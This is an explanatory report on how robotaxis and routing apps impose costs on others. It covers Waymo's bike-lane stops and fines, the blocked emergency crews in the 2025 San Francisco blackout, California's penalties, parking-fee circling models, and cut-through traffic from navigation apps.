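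Hanki's lawyers bring claims for negligence, a defective product, emotional distress and battery. Battery requires intent, which they define as knowing with substantial certainty that harm would follow. They argue that Waymo knew its drop-offs had the side effect of exposing cyclists to opening doors, and left the system running because changing it would have made the business less efficient and less profitable. This will be hard to prove without the company's internal records, and the lawyers state much of this argument "on information and belief", a phrase for things a party believes but can't yet demonstrate. Negligence doesn't require proof that Waymo knew the harm was nearly certain.

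The complaint also quotes a safety plan that Waymo filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Waymo states in the plan that its car "factors in compliance" with stopping and parking laws. Hanki's lawyers argue that the company's assurances to the commission are misleading because the cars routinely stop in prohibited places. Taken literally, though, the phrase fits a system that weighs compliance against other goals well. The case was still active in San Francisco Superior Court in June 2026, according to Hoodline.

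### When a fine is only a price

Waymo's fines since January 2025 have averaged $115 per ticket, up from $110 in 2024. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher quoted by Electrek, argues that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." Ottenheimer calculates that in 2026 the fines have cost $1.96 per car per day, less than any parking garage near Fisherman's Wharf would charge. He divides the fines among all of Waymo's Bay Area cars, so the cost per car working in San Francisco is higher, but even twice as much would be cheap.

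The cost of a single stop depends on the odds of a ticket. Suppose, purely for illustration, that officers ticket one illegal stop in 100. The average cost of an illegal stop is then

0.01 × $115 = $1.15.

If stopping close to the door is worth $3 to the company in saved driving time and passenger satisfaction, the company profits by stopping illegally and paying the fines. To remove that profit, the city would have to raise the fine to $300 or ticket about one illegal stop in 38.

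Charging a company for harm can make sense if the charge equals the harm. According to the economic theory of externalities, the company would then stop illegally only when the benefit was greater. But a parking fine doesn't closely match the harm. It is the same whether a bike lane is empty or full of commuters, and the company pays nothing for a stop that no officer sees.

A fine also can't change how a car behaves unless someone at the company acts on it. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that in November 2026 a Waymo drove through San Francisco with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield. The bill goes to the company, which can raise the weight on legality, correct the map or ban the fleet from an address. If it simply pays, the next car's choice won't change.

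Waymo replies that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city's program for fleets and keeps trying to improve. The number of tickets per car has risen, so the fines have probably not had much effect so far, though the company may have prevented many other illegal stops. A fall in tickets per trip, or at the addresses with the most tickets, would be better evidence of improvement. The problem will become more pressing if Waymo carries out its plan, announced in October 2026, to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 within 14 months.

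Waymo's fines have averaged about $620,000 a year since January 2025, roughly half a percent of the value of all the parking tickets that San Francisco issued in 2024. Two critics of the city exaggerate this income. Ottenheimer argues that San Francisco now profits from the violations and so has a reason to let them continue, while Herger accuses the city of harassing robotaxi companies to make a fortune.

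### Notices of noncompliance

Until recently, parking tickets were almost the only penalty California police could give a driverless car. Officers could leave them on the vehicle, but a ticket for a moving violation, such as an illegal turn, had to go to a human driver. When police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo in 2025, they could only report a "glitch" to the company (Carrier Management, 2025).

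Since July 1, 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can place the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the department, which issues permits for driverless cars. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer believes the car put people at risk and asks for a priority review.

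A notice carries no set fine. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the department will review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide what the company must do to correct it. This gives the state a way to demand a change to the software, which a parking ticket doesn't. But the process relies on the company to report its own violations. The California State Assembly paper notes that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the notice arrived. A company that fails to forward a notice could lose its permit or have it restricted, but only if the DMV learns that the notice exists.

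The DMV planned to include the notices in the data that companies must report, but no public count of them seems to exist yet. Without one, nobody outside the department and the companies can tell how often police issue them for stopping in bike lanes, or whether a notice has led to a software change.

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, a step so drastic that it had taken action against just two companies. Rules it adopted that month also let it reduce the number of cars, limit their hours or exclude them from certain areas and types of road. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo connected the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California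 freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Unlike a fine, such an order is a hard constraint while it is in force. The DMV could in principle use the same power to keep robotaxis off a street where they repeatedly block the bike lane. To get the restriction lifted, the company would have to submit data describing how it had fixed the problem.

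## Robotaxis that stopped and blocked emergency crews

A robotaxi can block a street even when nobody is getting in or out. If its software can't determine whether it is safe to continue, the car stops and sends a request for help to a person. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo cars sent so many requests at once that the people answering them fell behind. Stopped cars got in the way of two fire crews and an ambulance that day.

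### Why a car in doubt stops

Driverless cars generally follow this rule, Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). Waymo's remote assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car sends a question, an assistant answers, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need help at the same moment. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's questions disclosed how often their cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

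For a single car, stopping is usually sensible. Let p be the chance that going ahead causes a crash, C the harm the crash would do, T the wait for an answer in minutes, and h the harm the stopped car does to others each minute. Waiting does less harm than going ahead when

T × h < p × C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead carries a one in 10,000 chance of a crash, and a crash does 100,000 units of harm. Going ahead then does 10 units of harm on average. If the stopped car does two units of harm a minute to the drivers behind it, waiting does less harm as long as the answer comes within five minutes.

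A blackout raises both T and h. If an ambulance needs the street, h might be 20, which cuts the longest worthwhile wait to 30 seconds while answers are taking longer to arrive. A car that just waits for its answer, as Waymo says its cars do, doesn't check whether the wait is still worthwhile.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached safety. Engineering standards call for a driverless car that can't continue its trip to reach a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. He says a car that just pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that relies on a person to take over.

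### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 "stoppage events" there, meaning stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), though some were already parked out of the way.

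The figure of 1,500 counts stops, almost two for each car in the area, though some officials have since spoken of 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo also says that some stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits behind another stationary vehicle. The city can't check this, or tell a two-minute stop from an hour-long one, because Waymo has kept the detailed records confidential.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on February 13 jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car, and a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents, stopped Waymos blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41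 minutes.

Fire department records describe three blocked responses. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

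The third case began with a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. The city had sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 telling driverless-car companies to keep out of the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

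The agency warns that the effects of the stopped cars are difficult to separate from those of the outage itself. Dark signals and heavy traffic would have slowed ambulances even without robotaxis. Emergency dispatchers took about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. The fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with its usual 507.

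The count of 42 incidents is probably also too low, because city staff were busy with the emergency and often didn't write reports. The three fire department cases are better evidence than the total, because each record identifies a specific car that was in the way. They also roughly fit the statement by Waymo's representative to the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

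### Waymo's explanation

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the crossings did not involve a long stop. Cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go before crossing. Waymo told the commission that at about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped.

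Waits can grow quickly when cars request help faster than assistants can answer. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits stay short if 19 arrive each minute, but if 24 arrive, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait six minutes. Each request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it, but no car factors in that delay when it requests help.

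Stopped cars can also trap each other. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the images from that night were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 because the suspension did not immediately clear the streets. Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff replied at a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted to get riders to their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

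The backlog can't explain every blocked street. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3 p.m. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in those early hours, so something else probably stopped that car.

Waymo had set its rule for confirming dark traffic lights during its early deployment, and it has since changed the system. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. An internal alert goes off when these requests suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the company has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to put urgent problems first. But it wouldn't tell the city's supervisors when it would have more capacity to respond.

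### Austin and the Fourth of July

The blackout marker won't help when something other than a blackout confuses the cars. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours. The mayor wrote to the state that others had stopped in travel lanes and trapped public shuttle buses. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games.

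On March 1, 2026, a Waymo on its way to a pickup in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. The ambulance driver had to look for another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. A spokesperson for the local ambulance service told Axios that there was no "significant impact to patient care" (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*). The ambulance service had no obvious reason to protect Waymo, so its view deserves weight. But moving the car quickly depended on a trained officer being free to do it during a mass shooting.

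A robotaxi that stops for a siren, as a driver usually should, can still block a fire engine on a narrow street, where the engine needs the car to back up or pull aside. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described engines "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped, in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). By July 2026 the department's officers had written 31 internal reports about driverless cars. That month the federal road safety regulator told robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

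### Side effect or malfunction

There is a good case for calling the blackout stops a side effect. When a car's software was uncertain about a dark traffic light, the car did what it was designed to do, and the harm fell mostly on people outside it. Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves. Two sources of harm combined, because many vehicles followed the same rule at once and a rule that works on ordinary days was applied in a rare situation. When Waymo later changed the software, it gave the cars more information about outages and did not report finding a bug.

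The opposing argument is that the car is only part of the service. The rule was to stop and get help, which depended on the remote assistants as much as on the brakes. Waymo says that an answer "usually happens promptly", so a car that waits 20 minutes for one has not worked as designed, even if its software has. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", and a Waymo manager, Sam Cooper, admitted to the supervisors that "we did not perform well", as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

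The unanswered hotline was a plain failure, because its only purpose was to let emergency crews reach someone. The cars waiting in traffic lanes were a side effect of a rule that didn't allow for slow answers. More staff would fix the hotline and shorten the queue, but the cars would still follow the rule, which would do the most damage when no help was available. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. Koopman raises the possibility of an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

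### California's 30-minute rule

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1246, which lets cities and counties seek penalties from companies whose driverless cars block emergency crews. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a court may impose up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless car that obstructs or interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. An official who decides that remote staff can't reasonably solve the problem can ask the company to send a technician. The 30 minutes start with that request, which may come long after the car stopped.

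Most of the delays described above would fall outside this penalty, or might:

| Blockage | Delay on record | Would the 30-minute penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire crew at the substation | Length unknown; the crew moved the car | No, unless they had first waited over 30 minutes for a technician |
| Ambulance near 7th Street | 40 minutes | Depends on when the request was made and when the car left |
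| Fire crew near Grant Avenue | At least 10 minutes after the first call | Unclear |
| Transit vehicle in the blackout | 41 minutes | Only if the blackout counts as an emergency and an official asked for a technician |
| Parking area on July 4 | Hours | Only if it interfered with an emergency operation and an official asked for a technician |
| Ambulance in Austin | About two minutes | No, and Texas has its own rules |

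In the case of the ambulance near 7th Street, the deadline depends on when the 30-minute limit starts. If the 5:28 call counted as a request for a technician, the penalty would apply only if the car was still in the way after 5:58. But the city's filing describes that call as a request to move the car and first mentions a field team at 5:55, which would move the deadline to 6:25. On Grant Avenue, the dispatcher was on hold, so a company could argue that nobody had yet made a request.

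Another case is closer to the law's threshold of more than 30 minutes, counted from the request. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

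Other duties partly fill this gap. A company that fails to send a technician immediately when an official asks for one could owe up to $5,000, however short the delay. Companies must also answer their emergency hotlines within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that those last two rules, like the notices of noncompliance, come from an earlier law, AB 1777. Its regulations took effect on July 1, 2026, after the blackout. Even with these rules in force, an order to leave an area may not help much if a car is already stuck there.

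The penalties are modest. If all three blocked responses in the blackout had qualified, a court could have imposed at most $30,000 under the 30-minute rule. A court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was repeated, and may consider causes beyond the company's control. An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three cars and a technician at any incident within 10 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the 10-minute limit did not account for distance and traffic, and that the staffing ratio did not account for how often cars need help.

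The final law leaves response times to guidelines that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles must write by July 2028. It requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support, rather than setting a staffing ratio. This requirement addresses the backlog more directly than the fine does, but it doesn't apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars.

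## Driverless cars that would circle to avoid parking fees

After a driverless car drops off its owner downtown, it can park in a paid space nearby, drive to a free one farther out, go home, or keep moving until the owner wants it back. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, compared what these options would cost owners on trips to downtown San Francisco and found that keeping the car moving would be cheapest for about 40 percent of trips.

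The extra traffic would be an externality, because most of the delay would fall on other people. A car circling to avoid parking fees would save money when the street around it is jammed, whereas a car that parks at a hydrant because it is scored on walking distance gains nothing from blocking the hydrant itself.

### Why a traffic jam is a cheap place to wait

Driving slowly costs more per kilometer but less per hour. For an electric car moving at s kilometers per hour, Millard-Ball estimates the cost in dollars as roughly

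cost per hour = 0.23 + 0.123 × s.

The hourly cost of driving includes running the car's auxiliary electrical systems and expenses that grow with distance, such as tires, maintenance and electricity for the motor. An hour of driving costs $0.29 at 0.5 km/h, $0.48 at 2 km/h and $1.98 at 14 km/h, the average speed on the main downtown streets during the afternoon peak in 2017.

A car carrying a passenger should take a clear street, where each kilometer costs about 13 cents, compared with 24 cents at 2 km/h. A car that has to wait two hours should look for a jam. Each car that joins the jam slows it further, which makes waiting there cheaper for the rest. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by choosing what the others choose. The cars don't have to communicate to do this. If each one turns onto the slowest street at every intersection, they will gradually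 collect on the same streets.

### Comparing the four options

Suppose the owner is at San Francisco's Ferry Building, where parking costs $4 an hour. A typical block with free two-hour parking is 5.6 km away, and home is 18.3 km away, the average for these trips. With Millard-Ball's driving costs, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Two-hour wait | Eight-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to park | $8.00 | $32.00 |
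| Drive to a free street space and back | $1.46 | $1.46 |
| Go home and return | $4.76 | $4.76 |
| Circle at 2 km/h | $0.96 | $3.84 |
| Circle at 14 km/h | $3.96 | $15.84 |

Slow circling is cheapest for the first three hours. After that, the free space is cheaper because its cost hardly grows with time, even though the car would have to move every two hours. At 14 km/h, circling costs more than the free space even for a one-hour wait, so the result depends heavily on how slowly the cars can go.

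Millard-Ball applied this comparison to 86,453 trips on a typical weekday in 2015. In 39 percent of them, the driver already parked free, usually thanks to an employer, and nothing would change. In another 13 percent, the car would park free on the street, and in 8 percent it would go home. The average parking cost per trip would fall from $4.66 to $0.48.

Cheap parking would also encourage more people to drive. Millard-Ball uses a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, an elasticity of −0.3, which gives

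new trips ÷ old trips = (0.48 ÷ 4.66)^−0.3 ≈ 1.98.

The lower price would nearly double trips, while empty driving from circling would add only another 8 percent. The estimate of added trips is the least certain step, because it applies a typical price response to a 90 percent price cut and leaves out congestion, which would deter some people from driving. With other plausible elasticities and cruising costs, the total increase ranges from 62 to 152 percent. Millard-Ball calls the analysis an illustration of the likely size and direction of the effect, not a prediction.

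### Four thousand cars in a simulation

Millard-Ball simulated the cars in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a map of downtown San Francisco to find out how slowly they could go. The simulation added 7,500 circling cars, one every two seconds, and no other traffic. At each intersection, a car took the street with the slowest traffic or, in a tie, the one with the most cars. It avoided streets where at least 10 cars were all stopped and filled more than half the lane space, because a car stuck there might not get back to its owner in time.

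With 4,000 cars circling, less than 15 percent of the number parked downtown at the busiest time, their speed fell below 2 km/h. When the cars turned at random rather than seeking out slow streets, they went about 5 km/h faster, so seeking out slow streets accounts for much of the slowdown. Without the rule about standing traffic, speeds fell below 0.5 km/h.

The press release from UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, gave a different figure, saying that as few as 2,000 cars would slow downtown traffic to less than 2 miles per hour. Both figures could be right, since 2 mph is 3.2 km/h. But in the simulation, traffic slowed on only a small fraction of downtown streets, where the circling cars gathered. Buses and ordinary drivers would have slowed those streets further.

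### A charge for time on the street

Millard-Ball's remedy is to charge cars for using the road. If parking costs $4 an hour and circling costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 for each hour on the street makes them equal, and anything higher makes parking cheaper. The charge has to cover cars parked on the street as well as moving ones, or the free spaces would still be the better deal. With a charge of $4 an hour on all public streets, and a garage that is exempt because it is off the street, the two-hour wait costs:

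- Garage: $8.00
- Going home and returning, with 55 minutes of driving: $8.42
- Circling at 2 km/h: $8.96
- Free street space: $9.46

The car now parks in the garage. For an eight-hour wait, however, going home still costs $8.42, while the garage costs $32. Millard-Ball therefore proposes a second charge, based on distance or energy, to cover harms such as pollution, and suggests that a surcharge on empty cars could also discourage trips home.

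A distance charge alone would work badly. Adding $3.52 to the cost of an hour of circling at 2 km/h would require a charge of $1.76 per kilometer. At that rate, a person riding 18.3 km to work would pay $32. Halving a circling car's speed would also halve the hourly charge.

A city could stop the circling by offering cheap parking near downtown, much as many airports offer free waiting lots so that drivers picking up passengers don't loop around the terminal. The parking would have to cost no more than about $0.48 an hour, which would take a large subsidy and keep the low price that draws most of the new trips. Land is cheaper farther out, but driving to a free lot 3 km away and back costs $0.78, so circling would still be cheaper for waits of up to about an hour and a half.

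*Parking design and pricing for regular and autonomous vehicles* models a morning commute in which driverless cars drop people off and then go to a parking spot. It proposes parking prices that vary by time and place, along with a planned supply of spaces, as practical alternatives to congestion charges. These measures could spread out the traffic of cars that park, but if cars can circle instead, higher parking prices increase the incentive to circle.

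### Would anyone build such a car?

Brad Templeton (2019), in *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking*, raises four objections. Driving at a crawl is illegal and difficult. Running the car probably costs well over 50 cents an hour. Parking for driverless cars may cost less than that, because they don't need expensive central spaces. Governments can also easily stop the practice, since they would deal with a dozen companies instead of a million drivers.

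Circling could plausibly cost more than Millard-Ball estimated, because the figures for electric cars come from tests of ordinary Nissan Leafs, which lack a driverless car's sensors and computers. But drivers who paid for parking downtown spent an average of $2.94 an hour, so circling would have to cost six times the estimate before a typical paid space became cheaper.

The law against impeding traffic would apply to a car that drove slowly on an open road. It is harder to apply to the simulated cars, which chose busy streets and got stuck behind one another. Even if the objection holds, it addresses only part of the problem. When Millard-Ball assumed ordinary speeds of 14 km/h, just 6 percent of cars circled and congestion was much lower, but total driving still rose by 112 percent because most of the others drove to free street parking. The cheap parking Templeton expects would end the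 circling but encourage more trips.

Templeton's last point is the strongest. Carmakers need permission to put driverless cars on the road, and he doubts that they would risk it by including a "deliberately waste time" mode. Millard-Ball thinks a ban would be hard to enforce, because cars could vary their routes and an officer couldn't tell a circling car from one on an errand. But a regulator could tell the difference by demanding to see the manufacturer's software. A subtler version might escape notice, because, as one commenter on Templeton's post points out, a route planner that counts parking fees would send a car to its pickup by a slower road without any special mode.

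### What idle robotaxis do

Companies have so far deployed driverless cars only in fleets, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out, so nobody can yet check whether privately owned ones would circle to avoid parking fees. Robotaxis are an imperfect substitute because they earn money only with a passenger on board, and the company that owns them pays for every empty mile.

Waymo said in 2023 that its idle cars in Phoenix waited in legal curbside spaces. *How Self-Driving Cars Are Integrating—or Not—Into the Urban Fabric* (Ionescu, 2023) quotes the company's explanation: "Continuing to drive around would add to traffic congestion and be inefficient." Waymo has also taken over two floors of a condo building's garage in San Francisco, the Miami Herald reports. None of this contradicts Millard-Ball's expectation that an idle fleet would either circle or look for free street parking. Parking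 at the curb is the cheap choice where space is free and close to riders.

Waymo's cars still drive a great deal without passengers. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyzes 86 million miles that the company reported to California regulators between August 2023 and December 2025. Passengers were on board for 53.6 percent of those miles. The share with passengers began at 36 percent and leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. It rose slightly, to about 59 percent, from April to June 2026, according to monthly figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut. In that quarter, the cars drove 7.4 million miles while waiting for a request or repositioning, 4.2 million on the way to pickups and 16.6 million with passengers. These totals are incomplete because some filings withhold figures.

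Human drivers also drive many miles without passengers. Uber and Lyft cars in New York travel 0.49 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.71 for Waymo in California, according to a report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, described in Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026). Part of the gap may come from differences between New York and California.

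The mileage totals don't show why the cars were moving. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026) that robotaxis start from depots and must spread out across the city, whereas human drivers are already scattered because they start from home. The Hunter College report estimates that California's robotaxis spend about 58 percent of their empty time parked, which is inconsistent with circling by default but still leaves a lot of empty driving.

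The closest match to the predicted behavior came from Atlanta in 2026. Residents of a cul-de-sac told WSB-TV that empty Waymos kept circling through, with about 50 coming between 6 and 7 one morning. When a neighbor put a sign in the road, eight cars got stuck trying to turn around. Waymo said it had addressed the routing. The report doesn't connect the cars to parking fees, and the street was a quiet dead end, unlike the jammed streets in the simulation.

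### Parking, waiting times and scarce curbs

Later models suggest that robotaxis have a different reason to keep moving, which is to reach the next rider quickly. In a simulation of ride-hailing in Austin, Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* found that parking between trips cut empty miles by 25 percent in dense areas but made riders wait 18 percent longer. A company competing on pickup times might accept the extra miles.

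Ride-hail companies might benefit if every car had to park. Fakhrmoosavi et al. (2023) cite a model of San Francisco by Gao and colleagues in which compulsory parking for human-driven ride-hail cars raised demand by 5.3 percent and revenue by 22 percent. A company that parked its cars alone might not gain as much, because its rivals' empty cars would still add to traffic.

Scarce parking could have much the same effect as expensive parking. According to the Hunter College report, robotaxis in New York would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day if they could park for only 25 percent of their empty time. In a study funded by Waymo, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine simulated about 1,700 driverless cars in San Francisco. According to Streetsblog's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026), forcing the cars to circle instead of parking at the curb added more than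 200,000 km a day, or nearly 120 km per car. The study supports the claim that circling would add a lot of traffic, but it can't show that cars would circle if they had an alternative, because the simulation gave them none.

Waymo uses the study to argue for permits that let its cars wait at the curb. According to the op-ed responding to Waymo, the cars are already allowed to wait there if they follow the same parking rules and pay the same fees as everyone else. Free curb space for robotaxis would be a form of the subsidized parking that Millard-Ball warned against. However, it would reduce the fleet's empty miles, and robotaxi riders never paid for parking anyway.

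*Regulating Robotaxis* considers a tax on miles driven and a congestion charge, and argues that both are easier to impose on a few companies than on millions of car owners. Millard-Ball similarly argued in 2019 that a charge meets the least resistance before anyone owns the cars it applies to. Cities have been slow to use this opportunity. In March 2026, NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, noted in *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* that robotaxis were not subject to fees like those that ride-hailing companies pay.

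## Routing apps and traffic on residential streets

Drivers have followed routing apps through residential streets for more than a decade. Around the start of 2014, Amanda Dominguez began noticing long lines of cars crawling past a public housing project in the Boyle Heights neighborhood of Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (2015), she suspected that navigation apps were steering commuters around jams on the nearby freeway, and she worried about the traffic near an elementary school. Drivers who use a neighborhood's streets only to avoid a busier road are called cut-through traffic.

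### How an app chooses a route

A routing app such as Google Maps or Waze stores the road map as a network. Each junction is a point, and each stretch of road between two junctions is a link with a travel time. The app searches for the path with the lowest total time. It updates the travel times from the speeds of phones on the road. In 2020, according to City Monitor, a German artist pulled 99 smartphones in a handcart, and Google Maps registered a traffic jam.

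In an invented example, a driver wants to get from junction S to junction F. The main road passes through junction M, and a residential street passes through junction R.

| Link | Normal time (minutes) | Time during a jam (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, S to M | 3 | 3 |
| Main road, M to F | 3 | 8 |
| Residential street, S to R | 4 | 4 |
| Residential street, R to F | 5 | 5 |

The search starts at S and always continues from the junction the driver can reach soonest. During the jam, the driver can reach M in three minutes and R in four. The route through M takes 11 minutes in total to reach F, while the route through R takes nine. There are no other routes, so the app recommends the residential street. On a normal day, it would recommend the main road, which would take six minutes compared with nine on the residential street.

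A volunteer who edits Waze's map told AlgorithmWatch (*Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*) that Waze uses a faster version of this search called A*. At each junction, A* adds an optimistic guess of the remaining travel time to the time taken so far. The guess could be the time needed to drive in a straight line to the destination at top speed. This makes A* try roads that lead toward the destination first, and it still finds the quickest path.

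Every number in the example is a travel time. The total has no term for noise, for children crossing the street or for the number of cars the street can hold. Capacity affects the total only after the street fills up and traffic slows.

Much of the delay from app-suggested shortcuts falls on people who never took them. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes the traffic researcher Jane Macfarlane, who describes a junction where only the smaller road has stop signs. Planners chose that layout because traffic on the larger road was light. If apps send more cars along the larger road, those cars may still move quickly, while drivers at the stop signs wait much longer for a gap.

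### What a fixed penalty would change

A developer could add a fixed penalty to every residential link. With a penalty of 1.5 minutes, the residential route in the example scores 9 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 12, so the app keeps the driver on the main road, which scores 11. People who live on the street would still get directions home, because every route to their door includes the penalized link.

The penalty is a weighted term, so a large enough time saving outweighs it. In this example, it rules out shortcuts that save less than three minutes. If the jam gets worse and the main road takes 13 minutes, the app recommends the residential street again. The penalty would stop drivers from cutting through to save a minute or two on ordinary days, but it would do little on the worst days, when the most drivers want to leave the main road. It would also be the same for every car, no matter how many had already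 used the street.

The total penalty would depend on how the map divides the street, since ten short blocks would incur ten penalties and one long block only one. Overstating travel times avoids this problem. Germany's association of towns and municipalities recommended that mapmakers do this in 30 km/h zones, according to a Japanese report by Kubota, Ogino and colleagues.

Waze may already do something similar. Its volunteer editors sort roads into classes, from freeways down to streets, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the route calculation uses these classes. It is unclear how much the classes affect the routes, because the companies disclose little about how they calculate them.

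### Navigation devices and side streets in Japan

Kubota and colleagues investigated why a growing share of injury crashes in Saitama, a prefecture next to Tokyo, happened on narrow roads. Roads less than 5.5 meters wide accounted for about 23 percent of the crashes in 2005 and 28 percent in 2009. Crashes on these roads fell over those years, but crashes on wider roads fell faster. One suspected cause was the use of built-in navigation devices, which had become common in Japan from about 2000.

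In late 2009, 6,803 drivers answered a survey through the website of the Japan Automobile Federation. Forty-three percent said they sometimes looked for a shortcut on a navigation device's screen while driving or stopped in traffic. But drivers with a device were no more likely than drivers without one to cut through residential streets, and about 85 percent of each group did so. Those without a device relied more on paper maps and tips from friends.

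The survey is good evidence that drivers take shortcuts even without navigation devices. It is weaker evidence that the devices made no difference, because drivers were asked only whether they ever took shortcuts, so one who does so daily counts the same as one who does so twice a year. The answers also suggest that using a device to find shortcuts can be dangerous. Of the drivers who did so, 45 percent had come upon a street narrower than they expected, and 15 percent had been slow to notice a sign or a person stepping out because they were looking at the device.

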